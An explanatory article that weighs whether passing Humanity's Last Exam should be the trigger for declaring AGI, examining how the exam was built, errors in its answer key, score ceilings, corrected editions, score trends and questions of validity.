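# Should passing a very hard expert exam decide when artificial general intelligence has arrived?

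## The proposal to declare AGI by exam, and the argument against it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most or all of the cognitive work people can do. Several companies have made it their goal and some governments refer to it in official strategies, but there is no agreed way to tell whether it has arrived. One proposal is to have experts write the hardest exam questions they can and test AI systems on them. Once a system scored high enough, people would declare that AGI had arrived and begin whatever they had planned for it. The best-known candidate is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions with short, checkable answers, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025. Critics argue that such an exam measures something much narrower than general ability, and that governments,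 firms and schools that wait for a pass will start preparing too late.

### Benchmarks, and what AGI has meant

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. An older and easier benchmark, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), consists of multiple-choice questions, many of them at the level of an ordinary professional exam. One four-option question, reprinted in the Center for AI Policy's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), is about how people inherit malignant hyperthermia. Leading systems now answer more than 90% of MMLU questions correctly, according to the *Nature* paper that describes HLE, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium published in 2026 under the title *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. When scores are that high,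 a benchmark no longer separates the best systems from one another, which researchers call saturation. HLE's makers wanted a replacement on which the best systems could still improve, so they rejected any question that leading models could already answer.

The remaining questions are an odd mixture. One, quoted in Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), is "In Greek mythology, who was Jason's maternal great-grandfather?" Another, from the *Nature* paper, concerns a small oval bone that hummingbirds have on each side of the tail, embedded in the tendon sheet of a tail muscle, and asks for the number of paired tendons it supports. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and much of it is intelligible only to specialists. Few people could answer any given question, but each has one short answer that a program can mark.

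AGI is harder to define. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*) that the term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. They wanted to return to the older goal of a broadly capable machine. That goal had once included physical tasks. Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a later test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to enter a stranger's house and make coffee. Robots lagged behind, and the common definitions shrank to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's charter narrows the definition further to paid work, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems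 that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

These meanings still coexist. Stefan Bauschard counted six in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026), an essay for teachers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for instance, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities and reasonable consistency across them. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, cares about how efficiently a system picks up skills it was not built for. A system could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence in people or in machines.

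None of these definitions includes a way to measure AGI. OpenAI's charter definition doesn't list the work it refers to. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a graded scale of AGI levels in 2023 but did not specify which tasks should place a system on it. Arseny Moskvichev, an engineer at Advanced Micro Devices, said in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that "we don't know what we want," and so nobody has a reliable way to recognise it. Researchers responded by building tests that resemble student exams, and the benchmark became associated with the term AGI as a result.

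HLE's makers somewhat encouraged people to link the exam to AGI, though in more careful terms. *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024), Scale AI's September call for questions, described the aim as measuring how close "expert-level AI systems" were. Reuters' *Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) turned this into a project to determine *when* expert-level AI has arrived, which is already closer to setting a threshold than to measuring progress. "Expert-level" and "general" are different properties, but it is easy to move from one to the other, and by early 2026 the Live Science headline suggested that acing the exam might point to the first signs of AGI.

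### Three questions and one rule

People who disagree about HLE and AGI are often answering different questions. One is what the exam measures, which evidence can largely settle. Another is whether a system that passes counts as AGI. Evidence helps less with this question because the answer also depends on which definition of AGI one has chosen. A third is when governments, firms and schools should act. That depends on how long preparation takes and on the consequences of acting too early or too late, and someone could answer it without using the term AGI.

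One can consistently hold that HLE measures academic knowledge and little else, that a system with a top score is not AGI, and that a top score would still be a good moment to act. The title of Kevin Roose's New York Times column, *When AI passes this test, look out* (2025), comes close to this view, since it attaches a warning to a pass without making a claim about AGI. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that he does not think it matters whether current models are generally intelligent, because attempts to measure general ability do little to clarify what the models are good for.

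The rule under examination answers all three questions with one event:

> Declare AGI, and begin the measures meant for it, when an AI system reaches a set score on the hardest available exam.

The set mark is a threshold, the score at or above which a stated conclusion follows. A declaration is a public or contractual statement that a system is AGI. The pass also serves as a trigger, an observed event that sets off a decision agreed in advance, such as a safety requirement, a retraining fund or a new curriculum. Under the rule, nobody declares AGI or puts these measures into effect until a system passes.

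The rule does not set a passing score, and people suggest very different ones. AIM Research, in *What is Humanity's Last Exam*, reported that some commenters thought 50% or 75% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) might count as a significant breakthrough, while another said that a system scoring 90% would be "nothing short of ASI++", meaning something well past artificial superintelligence, let alone AGI. These remarks are anonymous and secondhand, so they carry little authority, but they show that people who accept the exam can still disagree widely about what a given score means.

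The "hardest available" exam can also change, since anyone can write a harder one next year and so raise the threshold. But the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, followed the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in arguing that HLE is very likely the last general-knowledge benchmark that humans will write and score, because a harder one would need AI systems to compose the questions. If that is right, "hardest available" will refer to HLE more or less permanently.

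The complete rule is difficult to find in print. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, is a prominent advocate of its first half. At a Stanford forum in March 2024, he said that the arrival date of AGI depends on the definition, and that AGI will come soon if the definition is the ability to pass human tests. Reuters reported the remark in *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years* (2024). TechSpot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says some form of artificial general intelligence* reported that he asked for an agreed definition with standardised tests, possibly bar exams, logic puzzles, economics tests and pre-medical exams. He also suggested a pass mark, performance "eight percent better than most people." This is nearly a threshold rule, although he had in mind ordinary human exams, which are far easier than HLE.

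Aye Capitalist offered a cruder version on a personal blog in *Artificial Intelligence and Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), written after xAI launched its model Grok 4. The blogger wrote that HLE contains the best questions humans can formulate, and that once a system has mastered them, no person or group will be able to devise a harder test. The blogger presumed that the systems would be superintelligent by then. Many people probably share the intuition that if the most knowledgeable humans can no longer stump a machine, nothing more could be asked of it.

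Neither Huang nor the blogger said when anyone should act. The second half of the rule is more a habit than a position people argue for. An institution follows it, perhaps without noticing, whenever it puts off planning until people agree that AGI has arrived.

### The case for a clear line

The best reason for a fixed exam and a fixed mark is that, without them, people can switch to a different definition of AGI whenever they like. In March 2026, Huang appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman proposed that AGI would mean an AI able to start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and asked whether this might happen within five to twenty years. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, as Fortune (2026) reported. He added that Fridman had not said the company must keep that value. Fortune noted that few AI researchers accept Fridman's definition.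 But Huang was free to accept it on the spot, without going back to the tests he had talked about at Stanford in 2024.

Other executives have made the term vaguer in other ways. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. In September 2026 his colleague Greg Brockman welcomed the public to "the AGI era", a claim that Bauschard considers hard to falsify. These executives have money and reputation at stake in whether AGI has arrived. So do sceptics, who can raise their demands each time a system meets the last one. If the pass mark is set beforehand, neither group gets to decide afterwards whether a system qualifies.

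Outsiders can also check a score. Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*, describes evaluation as low-cost because every question has a definite answer and a program does the marking. Anyone with access to a model can rerun the public questions and compare results. The makers also keep a private set of questions to see whether a model does suspiciously better on the public ones, which it may have met in training. Nobody can check "most economically valuable work" in a comparable way. According to the *Nature* paper, HLE is meant to give scientists and policymakers a common reference point. A contributor named Nguyen made a similar case in an article from Texas A&M University (2026), which presents the exam as a long-term, transparent benchmark. Nguyen called it a method for seeing where AI systems are strong and where they struggle, but did not propose using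 it to decide when AGI has arrived.

There is also a legal reason to use an exam. Mitchell points out that different definitions of AGI could change how policies that mention it apply, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the definitions is "simply impossible." A legislator who accepts this has to pick one definition, and a score on a published exam is about as definite as a legal condition can be. Agreeing on the score early would avoid an argument about definitions when the policy is needed, and people accept burdensome measures more readily while the need for them is still hypothetical.

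The exam's difficulty protects against false alarms, and it may also keep people from missing AGI when it arrives. Manuel Schottdorf, a neuroscientist at the University of Delaware who contributed a question to HLE, calls a good score "a necessary, but not a sufficient criterion" for true intelligence. A participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, similarly argued that a system that fails ARC-AGI-2 is not AGI, while a system that solves it may or may not be. If this also holds for HLE, the first true AGI will pass the exam, so a rule that waits for a pass can declare AGI too early but never too late. A defender can therefore grant that HLE is narrow and still say that nobody who watches the scores will miss the arrival of AGI.

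That defence assumes that passing the exam is necessary for AGI, which not everyone accepts. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises a test-based definition using an imagined creature whose mind is spread over four wolf-like bodies. Each body alone is about as clever as a wolf, but together they can hold a conversation. The post argues that an artificial system built this way would fail the definition's test, although any sensible definition should count it as AGI.

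### The argument against waiting

The opposing argument does not need the exam to be a bad one. It runs as follows.

1. The exam tests closed-ended expert knowledge, that is, questions with one known answer that a program can mark.
2. AI systems can have large effects on work, schooling, science and security before any of them passes the exam.
3. Preparation takes time. There is a lead time between the decision to prepare and the moment the preparation takes effect.
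4. An institution that waits for a pass before it starts is therefore likely to be unprepared when the effects arrive, so waiting for a pass is a poor policy.

The critics can cite the exam's own makers in support of the first premise. The makers wrote in *Nature* that high accuracy on HLE would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but "it would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence." Scale AI prints nearly the same warning above its table of scores. Live Science reported the makers as saying that a high score is "in no way indicative" of AGI, which is stronger than what they wrote, because "not alone" allows a score to count as part of the evidence.

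Academic critics go further than the makers. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) disagrees with commentators who see such benchmarks as charting a path to AGI. It gives the example of the bar exam. We can expect a student who does well on it to be a competent lawyer, because the understanding people need to pass carries over to the job. A language model acquires its ability to pass differently, so the same inference fails. Mitchell makes the same point about human tests in general. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) holds that benchmarks often measure competence in "closed worlds" of well-specified tasks, and that human-level intelligence is not "a single threshold". If so, choosing a different exam would not solve the problem, because there is no single line for any exam to mark.

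The second premise has the most everyday support. Science News reported that scientists were already using AI tools to create potentially lifesaving molecules, and that chatbots had disrupted assessment in classrooms around the world, while experts still disagreed about whether AGI was near. Bauschard bases his case on schools. He calls OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Brockman's announcement, "proto-AGI" rather than AGI. But he argues that a system can make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete without meeting every philosopher's definition of AGI, so education cannot wait for the definitions to converge. He does not discuss HLE's pass mark, but his argument also applies to it, because a pass mark is one more definition that a school could decide to wait for.

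The Center for AI Policy is the clearest case of someone acting on the argument about lead time. It published its appeal on 6 February 2025, about a week after HLE came out, when every leading system that the exam's makers had tested scored below 10%. Under the exam rule, there was no reason to act yet. The Center instead asked readers to press Congress for federal money that year for research into AI risks and into alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It conceded that a model with good benchmark scores may lack the organisational skill for useful independent research, but replied that developers were already selling "agent" tools to remove that weakness and that nobody should assume it would last. The appeal did not mention AGI or a score that a system would have to reach first.

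The argument depends mainly on premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 makes premise 2 plausible, because if the exam covers only closed-ended knowledge, a system may become able to operate a computer, or to carry out a long project unsupervised, without much change in its score. Critics also tend to leave one premise unstated, that starting to prepare too late is worse than starting early for something that arrives slowly or not at all. Without it the conclusion does not follow, because preparing too early also has drawbacks. The conclusion is only about waiting, so someone could accept every step and still use HLE to track progress, or even to decide when to say "AGI", as long as the preparations did not depend on it.

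The second premise is the obvious one for defenders of the rule to dispute. Scores on HLE have risen quickly. According to Live Science, the best result had reached 48.4% by 12 February 2026, about a year after the exam's release. If AI systems improve this quickly on hard exams, a pass could come well before the largest effects of AI, and measures that begin with the pass might still take effect in time.

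## How the hardest exams are built and what their scores report

HLE includes only questions that the AI models of late 2024 got wrong, which pushed the first scores close to zero. Reviewers also checked most answers only briefly, so even a perfect expert would probably score well below 100%. The 48.4% that an AI system had reached by February 2026 therefore doesn't measure how much of the world's expert knowledge it has.

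### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The makers offered $500,000 in prizes to attract question writers. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could co-author the paper. Nearly 1,000 people in 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, according to the *Nature* paper. Each question had to be original, with a short answer that experts in the field would accept and that a quick web search would not turn up. The makers ruled out open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything about weapons of mass destruction.

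Before reviewers saw any question, the leading models of the time tried to answer it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also tried those without images. A question that called for an exact answer went forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question went forward if no more than one model answered it correctly, since that model might have guessed. Researchers call this way of selecting questions adversarial filtering. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the exam's makers encouraged the writer to alter the question, for example by changing the number of options. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through.

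Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the 13,000 questions and suggested improvements, which left about 6,000 candidates. In a second round, the organisers and their most careful reviewers picked the final set. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) printed the reviewer instructions in the preprint that first described HLE. Under these instructions, an average review took three to five minutes, and reviewers didn't need to worry if they couldn't check an answer in that time. They could accept a question below graduate level if the models failed it, and could also accept a few questions on film and television trivia. The filter guaranteed that the questions were hard for the AI models of 2024. Most are also hard for people, but the makers relied on reviewers to judge this, often without time to try the questions.

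Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) describes the exam's first public edition, which had 2,700 questions. The makers invited the public to report errors until 21 March 2025. They also looked for questions that a model got wrong on its own but right with a search engine, and removed those whose answers a person could easily find online. They replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve and finalized the exam at 2,500 questions on 3 April 2025. About 24% are multiple-choice, with five or more options, and about 14% include an image.

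Another AI model, o3-mini, marks the answers. It compares a system's final answer with the answer key and accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction in place of a decimal. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem or to argue for any answer other than the one in the key, so a system that is right where the key is wrong gets no credit. Scale AI warns on its leaderboard that a different marker could judge borderline cases differently.

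The exam's private questions would be a useful safeguard if a rule attached consequences to passing. But Scale AI does not publish scores on those questions, so outsiders have to trust that someone is comparing the private scores with the public ones.

The mix of subjects also affects the total. Mathematics accounts for 41% of the questions, biology and medicine for 11%, the humanities and social sciences for 9% and engineering for 4%. A system that solved all the mathematics and nothing else would therefore score 41%. In early results on the questions without images, o3-mini answered 18.6% of the mathematics correctly, 5.2% of the humanities and 13.4% overall.

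### Why the first models scored close to zero

GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The makers had used all four models to filter the questions, so the models had already failed nearly every question on the exam. The makers acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. The scores weren't exactly zero mainly because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and some questions got onto the exam because a model that could have answered them happened to fail.

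Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions and one model attempts each of them once. It has no chance of getting 600 of them right and an even chance on each of the other 400, so it gets about 200 right. The makers discard those 200 and keep the other 800, so the model's score on the exam is zero. If they run the same model again, it still has an even chance on 200 of the remaining questions, so it gets about 100 of the 800 right and scores about 12.5%.

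Suppose a rival company releases a model that can also answer 200 of the original 1,000 questions, but whose strengths are unrelated to the first model's. Nobody removed questions because this model could answer them, so it scores about 20% on the exam. The best score has risen from 0% to 12.5% to 20%, although AI has not improved.

The effect on HLE is probably smaller because several models had to fail each question. If six models each had an independent 50% chance of answering a question correctly, all six would fail it only one time in 64. Real models also share many strengths and weaknesses, so a new model gains less from not having been used in the filter.

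Luck can affect scores more on multiple-choice questions. HLE has about 600 of them, and a program that picked one of five options at random would get about 120 right, which is 4.8% of the whole exam. The true figure is a little lower because some questions have more than five options. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored less than this on the entire exam. The filter used to choose the questions helps explain these low scores. It kept the multiple-choice questions that models had answered incorrectly, and many of these probably contain a wrong option that models tend to pick. A later model could gain a few points just by tending to pick different options.

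The exam's makers considered filtering more aggressively but decided to keep questions that models sometimes answer correctly by luck. They warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress, which seems right for the changes of a few points in early 2025. Luck can't explain a score of 40% or 50%, though, because three-quarters of the questions aren't multiple choice. A model that scores that high has either become much better at answering questions of this kind or was trained on the questions.

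### Wrong answers in the key

Adversarial filtering can also raise the share of questions with wrong answers. If a question writer supplies a wrong answer, models that answer correctly are marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer attached. If all 3,500 of those questions passed, they would make up 27% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. The reviewers caught some errors, but with only a few minutes for each question, they would struggle to fix that many.

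In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). An agent called Crow searched for published evidence on each answer, and independent experts also assessed the questions. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. For the remaining 20%, approximately, the verdict depended on how one interpreted the question. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

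HLE's makers replied in later versions of their paper. They reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with the official answer about 18% of the time. The rate would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if they had counted every question on which even one expert disagreed. They preferred the lower number because sometimes only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. They added that some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which a literature search could not confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

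The point about needing several reviewers is sound, so FutureHouse's figure is probably somewhat too high. The defence of "most plausible" answers is weaker, because the makers had told contributors that every question must have a specific, unambiguous answer. Even by the makers' own count, experts dispute nearly one in five answers in these subjects.

The makers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam. They asked students from top American universities to solve a sample of questions in full, let the question writers respond, and discussed each case until everyone agreed. They then removed or revised questions with similar faults and repeated the exercise on a new sample. Each sample had 200 questions according to the *Nature* paper, but 300 according to the preprint by Phan and colleagues.

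These rates put a ceiling on exam scores. If 15.4% of the answers in the key are wrong, an expert who answers every question correctly will score 84.6%. A sample of 200 questions has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so the ceiling could plausibly lie anywhere between 80% and 90%. Disagreement with the key is also not the same as an error in it, since the auditor may be mistaken, or the question may be ambiguous enough for an expert to match the key by luck.

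Because of this ceiling, a pass mark of 90%, which one commenter quoted earlier associated with something beyond superintelligence, may be out of reach for any system that answers honestly. A system that scored well above the ceiling would have to give the same wrong answers as the key, and the most likely explanation would be contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Middling scores also look better when measured against the ceiling. If a perfect expert gets 84.6%, then a system that scores 54.8% has earned about 65% of the marks available.

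The ceiling also casts doubt on the common claim that human experts score about 90% on HLE in their own fields. The results table in the *Nature* paper covers only AI models, and the audits, in which people solved sampled questions in full, suggest a lower number. If careful solvers disagree with the key 15.4% of the time, they score at most 84.6% on average, even before counting their own mistakes. Specialists might do better in a field with a cleaner key, perhaps mathematics, and worse in biology. Without a proper test of specialists on questions from their own fields, the 90% figure is too uncertain to use as a human standard that machines must match.

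### Corrected editions

For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the written solution, and several AI models tried each question eight times to show where they consistently disagreed with the answer key. The team's own experts then made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged, corrected and approved 1,143, and set aside 689 as uncertain because they lacked the expertise or evidence to settle them.

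Many of the 1,143 corrections to HLE changed only the written solution, which plays no part in marking, so they don't show that HLE had 1,143 wrong answers. The paper's scores allow a better estimate. If a model's score improves only on the questions whose wording or answer changed, dividing its gain on the whole set by its gain on those questions gives their share of the set. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 9.95 on the whole text-only set, which implies that the team changed the wording or answer of about 26% of the text-only questions. The scores of four of the other six models in the table give the same figure. Not all of these questions had a wrong answer key, since some had only an error in notation, and the models had already matched the old answers between 8% and 20% of the time.

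One of the corrections shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as an error. The question was about speculative decoding, in which a small AI model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often a model would accept its own draft if it did both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is mathematically correct, though an engineer who has run such a system might still prefer the original.

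The gains may also be overstated because AI models helped to identify the suspect questions and proposed some of the repairs. If the experts were at all inclined to trust the models, the corrected answer key will have moved towards answers that models already give, which would raise scores. This probably doesn't account for most of the improvement, since the human experts made the final decisions, but an audit by a group that doesn't build models would be more convincing.

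The corrections raised every model's score by 8 to 12 points and left the order of the seven models in the table essentially unchanged. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led both times, with 40.4% on the original text-only questions and 48.2% on the corrected ones. The errors in HLE therefore hardly mattered for ranking models, but they matter much more to someone who has promised to act when a model reaches 45%. Gemini 3 Pro missed that threshold on the original exam and passed it on the corrected one, without any change to the model.

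At least two more editions are now in use. The Center for AI Safety maintains HLE-Rolling, which it updates with feedback from experts. According to Scale AI's leaderboard, the center had also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set in its release of 17 September 2026. The makers intend researchers to move to HLE-Rolling once models reach what they call the noise ceiling of the original. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. All of these questions call for an open answer, so guessing among options no longer helps. The company now counts HLE-Diamond for 10% of its overall index and lists the original HLE as a legacy test.

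A rule that names "HLE" would therefore have to specify the edition. The original has a fixed answer key that even its makers expect to become outdated. With HLE-Rolling, the organisation that maintains the questions can raise or lower the effective pass mark whenever it updates them, perhaps unintentionally. This weakens the main attraction of using an exam, that nobody can adjust the standard afterwards.

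### The scores since January 2025

Published scores are easy to confuse because they come from different versions of the test. The video-call company Zoom complains in its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* that people often mix scores on the full exam with scores on the text-only part, and that the official leaderboard focuses on models that work without tools such as web search. The table below separates the question sets and leaves out results that companies obtained with tools.

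| Date | Full exam | Text-only questions | Corrected text-only questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 8.0% | 13.4% | |
| By early April 2025 | 18.8% | 18.6% | |
| By November 2025 | 25.3% | | |
| February 2026 | | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| 1 May 2026 | 46.4% | | |
| Late 2026 | 54.8% | | |

Phan and colleagues reported the early 2025 scores, which are o1's on the full exam and o3-mini's on the text-only questions. The April 2025 scores are the best results on Scale AI's preview leaderboard, which still used 2,700 questions, and in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). The 25.3% is GPT-5's score in the *Nature* paper, which the journal accepted in November 2025. Zhai and colleagues measured both February 2026 scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 46.4% in Wikipedia's table of Scale AI scores from May 2026, and the last figure is the top score on Scale AI's current leaderboard.

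The best score on the full exam rose from 8.0% to 54.8% in under two years. This is fast, but in the preprint the makers had called it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. The best score in Scale AI's results was still below 50% in May 2026. The 48.4% that Live Science reported in February 2026 is higher than Scale AI's best result nearly three months later, so it must come from another set of runs.

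Other lists show higher scores. Artificial Analysis ran HLE itself and in August 2026 ranked Claude Fable 5 first at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 second at 54.9%. These scores are close to Scale AI's top score, but Artificial Analysis tests mainly with text, so the two lists may not cover the same questions. In May 2026, LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, showed Claude Mythos Preview at 64.7% and Meta's Muse Spark at 58.4%. Scale AI had measured Muse Spark at 40.6%. A gap of nearly 18 points under the same model name suggests that LLM Stats mixes results from different test conditions, probably including tool use, so its 64.7% should not be compared with the full-exam figures in the table.

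Even within one list, the scores are less exact than they look. Scale AI gives its top result as 54.80%, plus or minus 1.94 points. If the pass mark were 55%, nobody could tell from this result whether the leading system had reached it. Scale AI sensibly ranks one model above another only if their margins of error do not overlap. A legal threshold would need a similar rule, such as requiring the whole margin to lie above the pass mark.

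### How confident the models are

The makers also ask each model to give a confidence from 0% to 100% with every answer. A well-calibrated model gets about half of its answers right when it gives 50% confidence. The calibration error measures how far a model departs from this. To calculate it, one groups the answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and takes the square root of the average squared gap. A model that gives 95% confidence for every answer and gets 5% right has an error of 90 percentage points.

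The first models gave wrong answers to expert questions with nearly full confidence. GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89, Gemini 1.5 Pro 88 and o1 83. GPT-5's error was lower, at 50, and the system at the top of Scale AI's leaderboard in late 2026 had an error of 39.

An overconfident model's calibration error falls automatically as its accuracy rises, so this improvement may not reflect growing self-knowledge. A model that claimed 94% confidence in every answer would have an error of about 91 when it got 3% of the questions right, and 39 when it got 54.8% right. The second- and third-placed systems on the same leaderboard are more revealing because their accuracy is nearly identical, at 46.50% and 46.44%. One has a calibration error of 20 and the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, has an error of 51. A pass mark based on accuracy alone would treat them as equal, but a doctor or engineer would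 be far safer relying on the one with the lower error, since its stated confidence gives some warning of when to check an answer.

Errors in the answer key also make the models' calibration look somewhat worse, because a confident, correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong. When Zhai and colleagues corrected the questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error on the text-only set fell from 45 to 36, so most of its miscalibration remained.

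### What the makers claim for a high score

HLE's makers have become more modest about the exam over time. In the preprint they described it as designed to be the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. In *Nature* they called it an expert-level benchmark and said they would use the abbreviation HLE instead of the original name. Both versions base the warning about AGI on the fact that HLE consists of structured academic problems, while research is open-ended and calls for creative problem-solving. The makers' contact address begins with "agibenchmark", which did not help readers keep the exam and AGI separate. In the *Nature* version they add that they hope HLE will hasten the move to benchmarks that test more dynamic and open-ended abilities.

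## Whether a high exam score shows general ability

The makers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) warn against inferring AGI from a high score alone. Fortune (2025) reported Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety as saying that once models scored over 50%, humans would have met their match in this respect. The article added that the countdown to AGI would then presumably begin. The best systems have since passed 50%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads the HLE ranking in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* with 61.4%.

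Someone who reasons from a score like this to AGI has to take several steps:

1. The system answers most of the questions on the exam.
2. So it could answer most new questions of the same kind.
3. So it has the understanding that a human expert would need to answer them.
4. So it can do most of the cognitive work that people do.

A high exam score is a fairly safe basis for expecting a model to do well on new exam questions, as long as the answers weren't in its training data. Conclusions about the model's understanding or general ability go well beyond what the exam tests, so they need separate evidence.

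### What an exam takes for granted about the candidate

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability people take it to measure. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, follows educational testing researchers in treating validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, not of the test itself. An HLE score could therefore be a valid basis for concluding that a system answers closed-ended expert questions well, but not that it is generally able.

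In their University of Sydney article comparing HLE with the bar exam, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter point out that passing the bar exam shows only that a language model can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions. It does not show whether the model could advise a nervous client or use good judgement in an ambiguous situation.

The bar exam works for people even though it doesn't test how they deal with nervous clients. Examiners can leave out many of the abilities a lawyer needs because nearly all candidates have them. Anyone who has learned enough law to pass can almost certainly also hold a conversation, remember last week's meeting and notice when a document is missing. The exam therefore tests legal knowledge, on which candidates differ. A machine may have that knowledge without the other abilities, so a passing score doesn't show that it has them.

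François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI puzzles, made a more general objection in 2019. As Krakauer summarises it in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), benchmark performance measures skill and not intelligence, and a developer can produce skill with enough training data. Suppose one student solves a type of equation after two examples and another needs ten thousand. They may get the same mark on a test of those equations, but a teacher who wanted to predict how they would cope with a new topic would want to know how each had learned. An HLE score likewise doesn't show how a model learned to answer the questions.

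More questions of the same kind would not show whether a model has general ability. Reynolds explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. But every one of them is also "grue", a made-up word for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date and blue if not. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. In the same way, a model's correct answers to legal questions fit both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at legal questions that come with the relevant text". These descriptions imply different results only on work that the exam leaves out, such as finding the current law and writing a memo about it.

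These arguments show that a high score *might* not carry over to other work. Riemer and Peter go further, writing that people in writing, project management or customer service learn "almost nothing" from the exam about which model would serve them best. This is a factual claim, and much of the evidence is against it.

### Scores on different benchmarks rise together

The best reply to the critics is that an exam can indicate abilities it never tests, if those abilities correlate with the ones it does test. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence, *g*, to explain it. If AI models have a similar common factor, a hard exam such as HLE may measure it, in which case the exam's lack of project management tasks wouldn't matter.

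AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category.

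Factor analysis and a related method, principal component analysis, use such correlations to give each model the single score that best accounts for the differences between models on all the tests. If 17 benchmarks were all correlated at 0.73, this score would account for (1 + 16 × 0.73) / 17, or about 75%, of the variation in benchmark scores. Published estimates are close to this or higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found 79.4% among recent leading models. Krakauer reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. For comparison, a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human test scores.

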